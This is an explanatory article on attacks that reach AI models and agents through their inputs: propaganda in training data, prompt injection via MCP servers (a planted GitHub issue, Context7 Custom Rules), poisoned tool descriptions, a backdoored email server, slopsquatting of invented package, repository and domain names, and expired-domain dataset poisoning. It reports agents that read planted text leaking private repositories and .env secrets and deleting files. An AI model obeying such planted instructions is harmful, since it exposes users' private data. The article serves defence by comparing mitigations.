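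DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked directly at training data. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab could not test whether a model had learned them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained only on data up to December 2023.

Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. The researchers gave Llama the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But they could not get Llama to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter and deduplicate their data,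 so a page in the archive may never reach a model. Common Crawl missed most of the text from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, because its sites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, which seems too confident given these results. If they do, blocking the network's domains in search will not undo the effect on those models.

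### What search and chatbot companies do about it

In 2026 Google widened its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google looks for violations with software and, where needed, human reviewers, and it may rank offending sites lower or remove them from the results. The Pravda network fits an older part of the policy, which forbids copying or translating other sites' material across many pages and spreading it over several sites to hide the scale. Germain's article is a harder case because it was a single original page, and software can't easily tell from the text that he meant to fool an AI system.

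Blocking known sites has limits too. NewsGuard notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that its claims remain available from the outlets it copies. An attacker can also publish on somebody else's site. Established sites may suit attackers partly because Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its advice to site owners on spam posted by users, which now names tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps.

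Chatbots can also report that sources disagree, but this can make a fabricated claim look credible. In the academic test, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim. About a third of them said that reports conflicted, and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users when a query hits a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. Google already shows people such warnings, though inconsistently.

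The remaining option is not to answer. In January 2026, Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches after *The Guardian* found inaccurate health information in them, according to Gizmodo. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the general problem of manipulation and were working on it. OpenAI said of bixonimania that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, but neither statement included measurements.

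A chatbot could decline to answer whenever it finds only one source, which would have stopped the hot-dog ranking on its first day. But it would also leave many legitimate questions unanswered, since a small shop's own website may be the only page that gives its return period.

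## Planted entries and altered tools reached through MCP servers

Besides searching the web, an agent can use MCP servers to read a company's code, look up software documentation or send email. An attacker can plant content for a legitimate server to fetch, or can write a malicious server or alter an existing one. A defence against planted content often doesn't stop a malicious server, and vice versa.

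### What a model receives from a server

Suppose the retailer connects its support assistant to an MCP server that tracks orders. The client, which is the application the model runs in, requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, which contains its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The client puts these definitions into the model's context, typically before the customer asks anything. When she asks where her laptop is, the model writes a call that names the tracking tool and gives her order number. The server's code looks up the order and returns a result. The client adds this result to the context, and the model uses it to answer her.

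The model reads a tool's definition and its results, but not the code that runs in between. That code often has considerable access. For example, heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that GitHub's MCP server works through the user's own account. The server can therefore reach the user's private projects.

MITRE ATLAS distinguishes tools that work as intended but return planted data from tools that an attacker has poisoned. It divides poisoned tools by the part the attacker controls.

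| What the attacker controls | ATLAS entry | Maturity | Must the model act on the attacker's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that an honest tool fetches | T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible | Yes |
| A tool's description or instructions | T0110.000 Definition and Instructions | Demonstrated | Yes |
| A tool's code | T0110.001 Implementation | Realized | No |
| The results that a malicious tool returns | T0110.002 Runtime Response | Feasible | Yes |

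Planted data and a malicious tool's results can look identical to the model. Suppose a tracking result contains an instruction to give the customer a certain phone number. An outsider may have typed it into the delivery notes, or the server's developer may have programmed the server to add it. If an outsider typed it, the retailer can delete the note, but if the developer added it, the retailer has to remove the server and distrust everything else it returned.

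### A public issue and a private repository

In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, planted text for GitHub's official MCP server to fetch. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, a post meant for bug reports and suggestions, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue on the game's repository, worded as a suggestion to give the game's author more recognition. Then, playing the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop to look at the open issues.

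The agent fetched the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories through the same server, then put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The server worked correctly, returning the issues the user had asked for and opening repositories the user was entitled to read. Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub integration, but says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Simon Willison names three conditions that together make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all three,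 so the attack could work even if the user had connected nothing else.

Invariant Labs gives no success rate. It also says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, without naming them or giving figures.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. After reading the game's issues, the agent could no longer open a private repository, even if an issue contained instructions to do so. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as updating a shared library together with the program that uses it. And the agent could still follow malicious instructions within the public repository, for instance by weakening the game's code. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, but the rule is simple enough to evaluate without relying on the company's word.

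### Instructions in a documentation service

Context7, run by Upstash, supplies coding assistants with current documentation for software libraries. Shannon, an engineer at the company, writes in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that anyone can submit a repository or website to the service. An attacker can therefore add text without hacking it.

*External Data Sources + MCP Servers = Potential New Risks* (Pik, August 2025) reported that the security company Backslash had found ways to poison AI-written code through Context7. Pik gave no technical details. He attributed the problem to connecting third-party text to an agent without controlling what the agent does with it, and did not call it a vulnerability in Context7. Context7's documentation already included a disclaimer that it could not guarantee the accuracy or security of community contributions.

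Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a flaw that Noma Labs found in Context7. Its Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainer write instructions for AI assistants, which Context7 passed on unchanged. An attacker could register a library with a GitHub account, add malicious rules and wait for a developer to ask about the library. In Noma's test, the coding assistant searched the developer's machine for .env files, which often hold passwords and keys. It sent their contents to a repository that stood in for the attacker's, then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up.

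Custom Rules made the attack harder to defend against than a planted sentence in ordinary documentation. A developer can tell an assistant to treat documentation only as material to read, but Custom Rules were useful only if assistants followed at least some of them. The attack still depended on someone asking about the attacker's library, so an attacker with a new, unfamiliar library would probably have reached few victims.

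Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and released a fix on 23 February. The fix sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. The magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck, which publishes vulnerability advisories, rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The ratings may differ partly because VulnCheck's assumes serious harm to the systems connected to Context7 but none to Context7 itself.

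Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes the operator's current filter. A classifier looks for injections and signs of malware, and suspicious content goes through further checks. The page concludes that this makes the documentation safe to use, a much stronger claim than the old disclaimer, but it gives no miss rate or false-positive rate. A classifier of this kind might also miss documentation that gives bad advice in a normal tone, such as recommending an outdated package with a known flaw.

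Context7 also ranks libraries partly by a trust score. Shannon writes that for repositories, the score draws on account age, activity, followers and stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate signals like these. One way for a library to get Context7's "verified" checkmark is for its owner to claim it. Taken literally, this rule would let an attacker get a checkmark by claiming his own library. The checkmark does not affect ranking yet, but Shannon says Context7 plans to make it a factor.

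An outside review of the tool can't rule out planted documentation either. In April 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context7-mcp* (2026) audited a package that teaches agents to use Context7 and rated it safe. It also listed the documentation the package fetches as a possible source of indirect prompt injection and found no markers separating that text from instructions. The safe rating applies to the package, and an attacker can submit new documentation after the audit.

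### Altered descriptions and agent skills

An attacker who publishes a tool can put instructions in its description. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers. Its description tells the agent to first read a private login key from the user's disk and pass it as an extra argument. The tool's code contains nothing malicious and returns the right sum, but the server receives the key and records it in its logs.

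Users may not notice a poisoned tool description, because the client can send the model a fuller version than it shows on screen. The description can also influence an agent that never calls the tool. Definitions from all connected servers usually share one context, so a weather tool's description can include instructions to change how the agent uses a trusted email tool. MITRE ATLAS calls this tool shadowing.

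Agent skills raise the same problem more acutely. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Because users want instructions from a skill, a filter can't reject a passage merely for telling the agent what to do and must instead check whether the passage fits the skill's stated purpose. Upstash built a separate detection system for skill files because of this difference from ordinary documentation.

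Attackers have already published poisoned tools. The ATLAS entry for this technique, T0115.002, cites a report on cryptocurrency theft through skills for the agent ClawdBot. According to ATLAS, tool registries may be largely unregulated and may contain many poisoned tools, but it gives no count. Any count would depend on the definition, because ATLAS excludes packages that only use a skill to deliver ordinary malware, while a security company scanning a registry might well include them.

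### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service companies use to send email from their software. It had an official MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The early versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi Security, the company that found the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

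Suppose the retailer's assistant used this package to send a customer a refund notice.

| | Before the update | Version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Description the model reads | Sends an email | Sends an email |
| Call the model writes | Send this notice to the customer | Send this notice to the customer |
| What the server passes to Postmark | The notice, addressed to the customer | The notice, addressed to the customer, with a hidden copy to the outsider |
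| Result the model reads | Sent | Sent |

Everything the model reads or writes is the same in both columns. The server's code added the extra recipient after the model had finished its part, so the attacker didn't need to deceive the model. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the same emails. CaMeL checks the program's call to the server, not what the server then does with it, so it would have helped only if a policy had blocked the server altogether. Koi Security writes that an AI assistant will also obey a tool that tells it to copy emails to a strange address. That may be true of some assistants, but this package gave the model no such instruction.

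ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 15 September as the upload date for postmark-mcp. If that is right, the clean versions were public for about two days before the malicious update. The borrowed name and code probably did more to win users than the package's record did. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. Accounts of the case often describe a longer period of trust. Koi Security says the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routine before it turned malicious, and refers to tools that are legitimate for months. ATLAS calls this pattern a rug pull (T0109): an attacker publishes something useful, gains users, then pushes a malicious update after they have stopped checking.

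The number of victims is uncertain too. Koi Security estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, which it calls a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, treated these as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at 1,643, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week over a long period. Some of those downloads will have been of clean versions, and an automated system can download a package that nobody runs.

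After Koi Security contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but existing installations kept sending blind copies of emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the update. Users had to remove the package themselves and change any passwords or keys they had emailed since the update.

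### Which defences stop which attack

Common precautions include pinning versions, reviewing changed descriptions, limiting each server's permissions and requiring a person's approval for sensitive calls. The table shows how they apply to the cases above.

| Defence | Planted data (GitHub issue, Context7 rules) | Altered description (the adding tool) | Altered code (postmark-mcp) |
|---|---|---|---|
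| Pinned version | No effect | Stops a later change to an installed package | Stops a later change to an installed package |
| Review of changed descriptions | No effect | Stops a later change | No effect |
| Separate permissions per server | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Approval of sensitive calls | Can stop it | Can stop it | Misses the hidden copy |

Pinning means installing a fixed version and refusing automatic updates. Pinning an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have kept a company's emails private, but pinning 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious line. Pinning works only for software that runs on the user's side, because the operator of a remote server can change its code at any time. Pinning can also delay fixes. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130*, the US government's entry for the Context7 flaw, lists all versions up to 2.1.2 as affected.

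Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents a program that sits between the client and its servers and checks tool descriptions. It records each tool's description on first use. If the description later changes, it blocks the tool until the user approves the new one. It can also scan descriptions for injections and strip terminal control codes, which can hide text from a person reading the screen. A description that is malicious from the start becomes the approved version unless the scan or the user catches it. The program would have let postmark-mcp through because, according to Koi Security, only the code had changed.

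Limiting permissions is the one measure that helps in every column, but it stops an attack completely only when the server doesn't need the data the attacker wants. If the GitHub server had been able to access only the game's repository, the planted issue could not have exposed the private ones. Invariant Labs objects that fixed permissions are often too rigid for the work people give agents. An email server must read the emails it sends, so limiting permissions could have kept postmark-mcp away from the company's databases but not from its messages. Separate permissions also don't keep the servers' text apart, so a poisoned description on a server with no access to anything can still influence calls to a server with broad access.

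Asking users to approve tool calls prevents harm only if they see the harmful step and recognise it. In the GitHub case, a user who had asked about issues in a game would have seen a request to open a private repository. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Asking only about unusual steps, such as reading private files or publishing something, would give users fewer requests to click through. Approval would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because the user would have seen an ordinary email to the right customer and approved it.

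The extra recipient was visible outside the assistant. Koi Security advises users to search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain. An operator who doesn't yet know the domain could compare the recipients in the mail provider's log with those in the agent's calls and investigate any address that appears only in the log.

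## Names that models invent and attackers register

The attacker behind postmark-mcp used the name of a real service. Attackers can also register a name that no real project uses but that language models recommend anyway. When a developer asks an assistant for code, the answer often includes an install command, such as "pip install" or "npm install" followed by a package name. The command fetches the package with that name from a public registry, PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the model made up the name, the command fails unless someone has registered it. When an attacker has done so, the developer's computer downloads the attacker's package and may run its code during installation.

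Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register an available package name, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can find suitable names by asking models thousands of coding questions and checking which recommended packages don't exist. (MITRE ATLAS lists the search as T0062 and the registration as T0060.) Churilov puts the cost of such a search across five models at about $1,160. The attack is called slopsquatting, a name that Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls posting on Mastodon after another developer suggested it.

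In an early demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, one name that kept coming up was huggingface-cli, where the correct package was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads will have come from automated systems that copy or scan the registry, and some from people who guessed the name themselves, which is easy to do.

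### How often models make up package names

The largest early measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), published at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models programming tasks, half from Stack Overflow and half written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only Python, so there were 30 tests of 19,200 tasks each, which produced 576,000 code samples.

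The packages that code needs are hard to tell from the code alone, because the module name in an import statement can differ from the package name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways: they looked for install commands, which occurred in 7% of the output, asked each model which packages its own code required, and asked it which packages the original task required. The models produced 2.23 million package names in total, counting repeats. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries' January 2024 lists, including 205,474 distinct names.

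The 19.7% is thus a share of package mentions, not of code samples. Most mentions must have come from the two follow-up questions rather than from install commands that a developer might paste straight into a terminal.

Each invented name came up only about twice on average, but an attacker needs names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating a prompt a few times. However, the test repeated the exact prompt on the same model, so it doesn't show how often users who word their questions differently would get the same name. Most of the distinct names (81%) also appeared in the output of only one model.

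Few of the invented names looked like misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of those for Python were within two characters of an existing package name, and almost half differed by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python, and only 0.17% were packages that had been deleted from the registry. A registry that blocks names resembling popular packages, a common defence against typing errors, would miss most of the invented names.

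The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024. The table sets its rates beside two tests from 2026.

| Test | Models | What the rate counts | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three commercial GPT models | Package mentions | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Thirteen open models | Package mentions | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 | Package mentions | 3.6–5.0% |
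| Churilov | The same five | Responses with at least one invented name | 2.2–3.4% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, some very small | Python package mentions | 24.7% |

Churilov ran the 2024 prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, but its rate of 4.8% no longer stands out from those of the commercial models. Overall, the rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models two years earlier. Measured per response, a developer who makes 100 requests like those in the test should expect two or three answers with an invented name.

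These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2024. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models to list packages, so the two studies probably caught different kinds of mistake. GPT-5.4-mini also declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts, which lowers its rate per response. The prompts have been public since the first study, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

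In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a test from August, eight small models still invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Wrongly counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov made a related mistake in earlier versions of his paper, where he counted some correct import statements as invented packages. For the November 2026 version, he checked every name against the live registries, and all five of his rates fell by about a fifth.

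That check also reduced the number of names that all five models invent from 127 to 104. These names are the most valuable to an attacker because registering just one could reach the users of four AI companies.

### react-codeshift in 237 repositories

An invented name can also spread without any model repeating it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift on npm, a package that had never existed. He reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to run it.

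The name react-codeshift blends two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 machine-written agent skills to a public repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for the agent to run react-codeshift through npx, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The commands included file paths of the kind a real tool would have.

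All 237 repositories go back to that commit. About 100 are copies that keep the file in its original place, one user copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. The count therefore reflects one invention copied many times. None of the repositories was major.

Before npx installs a new package, it asks for confirmation, and Eriksen expects most people and agents to agree. After he claimed the name, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and then between one and four a day. Other unused names he had registered got 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and then none. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill, though they could also have come from people, including some who were curious about the name. The package was an empty placeholder and harmed nobody.

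Such gaps can also come from software documentation. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, which included a command to run an npm package that nobody had published.

### Malware under names that models suggest

The npm package unused-imports was malicious. The tool developers want is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, but the shorter name was still getting roughly 233 downloads a week in early 2026. These downloads can't be attributed to AI assistants from the count alone, because a person could also leave off the prefix and the count doesn't show who made each request. The count also doesn't measure infections, because npm can replace a malicious package with a harmless placeholder, which anyone who later requests that name will get instead.

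Churilov looked for malware more systematically and found that at least 23 of the names suggested by the five models he tested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. One more invented name became a malicious package after he ran the models. These are confirmed malicious packages, but it isn't clear that the attackers got the names from a model. The attackers may have thought of the names independently, and in the 23 older cases, the models may have picked up the names from text about the packages.

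Registrations of any kind are rare so far, with about 1% of the invented names registered within six months. Churilov was able to test whether publicity speeds this up because a list of his names had accidentally been public for those six months. The names on it were registered at about the same rate as those he had kept private. His 95% interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but with a base rate of 1%, publicity could still have doubled or even tripled registrations.

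### HalluSquatting: the invented resource gives the agent instructions

A slopsquatting package does its damage when its code runs. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues described a variant they call adversarial HalluSquatting, in which the resource registered under the invented name contains text that an agent reads and obeys. The attack combines a registered hallucination with indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's email address or a place in any index.

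Their first target was GitHub, where a project's address consists of its owner's username and the project's name. Users tend to remember only the project's name, so when they ask a coding assistant to clone (download) it, the assistant has to fill in the owner. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the command to clone each of 15 projects, 100 times per model and project. For five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, the models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time. For ten popular projects created in 2025, they got it wrong 92.4% of the time, most likely because the projects were too new to be in the training data. A later model may get these ten right but would have the same problem with projects newer than its own training data.

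An attacker can't exploit all of those errors. Often the model named a real GitHub user who had nothing to do with the project, and nobody else can register that username. The username was free in 27% of the answers about recent projects. In many of these answers, the model used the project's name as the owner's name. An attacker who knows this pattern can register such usernames for newly popular projects without querying a model.

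Web search makes a large difference. Spira and colleagues found the following in 1,381 runs of the coding assistant Cursor CLI that produced an address.

| | Correct project | Wrong project or owner |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| It did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

Whether an assistant searched depended on the model and on small differences in wording. When told to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Gemini searched in 2% and Claude in 49%. Users can't practically know which phrasing is safe, but they can avoid the problem by pasting the project's full address.

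To test the complete attack, the researchers registered the username that models most often invented for one popular project, then tested six coding assistants with 20 attempts per configuration. Depending on the configuration, the assistants fetched the planted project in 7 to 20 of the 20 attempts, and the payload worked in 20% to 65% of attempts. In some configurations, the payload was a script that searched for passwords and keys, and the project's introductory text described it as a routine installation check. In others, the payload was an instruction in that text to send out a summary of the conversation. Some assistants read the text as soon as they had fetched the project, while others read it only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

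The second target was ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users run on their own machines. When a user asks for a skill by its displayed name, the assistant has to work out the skill's ClawHub identifier. It sometimes drops a word or turns the displayed name into an identifier that doesn't exist. In 127 of 140 attempts (91%) with 14 skills, the assistant produced an identifier that was available to register. For ClawHub's second-most-downloaded skill, four different models produced the same available identifier in 38 of 40 attempts. The 14 skills had the kind of names that cause these errors, so the 91% rate doesn't apply to the marketplace as a whole.

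All of this was a test. According to the paper's ethics section, the researchers published only harmless copies of the original resources and added the malicious parts on their own machines. They removed the registrations afterwards. They argue that an attacker could use the method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but they didn't try it at that scale. Because the public copies were harmless, the malware checks at GitHub and ClawHub also had nothing to detect.

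Most of the companies they notified did not consider the problem their responsibility. GitHub replied that creating a project under an available name is expected behaviour. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenClaw considered the report out of scope for their security programmes, and Google passed it to a product team. ClawHub accepted that invented identifiers are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones.

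### Invented web addresses

Models also make up web addresses, and a domain name is nearly as easy to register as a package. Netcraft, an internet security company, asked a model where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as what the login page is when a bookmark has stopped working. Apostol reports in *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* that 34% of the 131 hostnames the model gave were wrong. Most of those were unregistered, parked or inactive, so an attacker could have taken over many of them. Smaller brands are more exposed because they appear less often in training data, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk*.

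Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much broader study, *Phantom Squatting*, in June 2026. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and got 2.1 million different addresses, 37% of which led nowhere. It wrote the prompts to encourage the models to invent addresses, for instance by asking about services that might not exist, so the 37% is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use.

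Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could register, but this figure doesn't fit its own breakdown. Of the roughly 809,000 addresses that led nowhere, it classes 89% as wrong pages or subdomains on existing domains, which an outsider can't register. Only about 87,600 addresses had an unregistered domain, so they can't contain 250,000 different ones.

The team then watched for new registrations of the domains on its list. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain on 31 March and used it for a fake shop that stole card and identity details. In another case, criminals registered a domain 51 days after the models produced it and offered a malicious Android app there. The article lists three more cases, with lead times of 35 to 45 days.

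These were real criminal sites, unlike the test registrations by Lanyado, Eriksen and Spira's team, but the evidence that the criminals exploited names invented by models is weak. Unit 42 found that the postal attacker had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, and infers that the attacker and the defenders both got the domain from a model's predictions. The files show that the attacker used AI to write the site, but not that the attacker used it to choose the name. Phishers have long registered a brand's name with "login" or "business" attached, and a watchlist with that many plausible names for 913 brands will match some of their choices by chance. In the case of a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the criminals had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. Unit 42 counts this as support for its theory, but it is equally consistent with people and models both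 choosing the obvious name. The article also identifies no victim who reached any of these sites through a chatbot.

The watchlist may be useful even if the criminals never consulted a model. A domain that is a few hours old has no reputation for filters to check, but defenders can use a list of likely names to decide which new registrations to examine first.

### What stops a bad installation

The simplest check is to look a package up in the registry before installing it. This blocks names that nobody has registered, which would only have caused an error message, but lets through those an attacker has registered. By Churilov's count, a lookup would catch about 99% of invented names, but any attack would be in the remaining 1%. Checks built into the model have the same weakness. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that checks package names while the model is writing them, but such a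 system depends on the list it consults. Churilov notes that training models to avoid unregistered names has this weakness too, because an invented name counts as valid if an attacker registers it early.

Suppose an attacker registers an invented package on day 0. One of the retailer's developers installs it on day 3 and another on day 30, and on day 31 the company's build server installs the second developer's project again. The table assumes that nobody has reported the package by then.

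| Defence | Day 3 | Day 30 | Rebuild on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| List of approved packages | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Two-week wait for new packages | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Lockfile | No effect | Records the malicious version | Installs the same version |
| Isolated installation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

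Only the approved list blocks all three, because it excludes any package that nobody has approved, whether or not anyone knows the package is malicious. Spracklen and colleagues consider such a list more effective than a registry lookup but call it blunt, since somebody has to keep checking and updating it. A few hundred packages are probably enough for a company that builds similar software every month, but they won't be enough for a researcher who tries a new tool every day. Whoever approves the packages also has to check more than download counts, which attackers can inflate.

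A waiting period gives registries and security firms time to find malware before the company installs a package. A two-week wait would have been enough for them to catch postmark-mcp if the rule had also covered updates. But an attacker can register a name and leave it alone until the wait is over, which is worthwhile if models repeat that name reliably. The wait also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them.

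A lockfile pins every package in a project to an exact version, usually with a checksum, so if a developer adds the wrong package, later installs will fetch it too. A one-off npx command for a package outside the project, like the one for react-codeshift, doesn't use the lockfile.

Isolation means installing and running the package in a container or virtual machine that has no passwords, private files or unnecessary network access. Turning off installation scripts protects less, because the package's code still runs when a program loads it, and with npx it runs immediately. A container doesn't protect the data inside it. The NanoClaw project, whose assistant runs in a container, told Spira and colleagues that their attack had stayed inside the container, but that anyone with access to an agent can extract all the data the agent can reach.

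Model developers can reduce the number of invented names. In the August 2026 test, retrieval cut the rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues cut one model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by training it further on answers that contained only real packages, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. For coding agents that fetch projects or skills, the Cursor results suggest that requiring a search before each download is the better option, though 6.6% of the searched cases still went wrong.

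Defensive registration means registering an invented name before an attacker does. Eriksen did this for react-codeshift, and it protects even people who never hear of the problem. It suits a single name that is known to be spreading, or the 104 names that all five models share. It can't cover all 205,474 names, and new models will invent more. Spracklen and colleagues decided against publishing empty packages on PyPI, partly because they thought it would mislead users and might break the registry's terms. A registry could instead reserve the names itself, which would block them without filling the catalogue with placeholders. It would need a way to release a name to a real project.

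## Poisoned training datasets: expired web addresses and the 250-document experiment

Attackers can also poison training data by registering expired web addresses. Many image datasets are lists of addresses and don't contain the images, so the new owner of an address can change what is downloaded from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described this attack and another, in which someone edits a public page just before a dataset's makers copy it. Neither attack requires owning the dataset or breaking into it.

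### Images that change after the list is made

LAION-400M, a dataset for training models on images and text, has about 408 million entries. Each consists of an image's address and a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Storing the images would be expensive, and distributing them could raise privacy and copyright problems, so developers download them from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. Carlini and colleagues call their attack split-view poisoning because the maintainers and developers see different content at the same address.

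When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what the site returns. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. By buying the domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for at most $60 a year at 2023 prices. An attacker could also have controlled 0.01% of COYO-700M, a newer dataset, for at most $60 a year.

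Poisoning can work with far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers chose images whose captions already contained the label they wanted, on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The model then gave the wrong label to the targeted image in 60% of cases. The $60 estimate is for any images, so an attacker with a particular aim might have to pay more.

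The attack affects only developers who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message instead of an image, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes as a defence. A hash is a short string computed from the exact contents of a file. A dataset's maintainers publish the hash of each image, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added such hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they received.

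The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a site resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who applied the check would have lost 1.8 million images, probably nearly all harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

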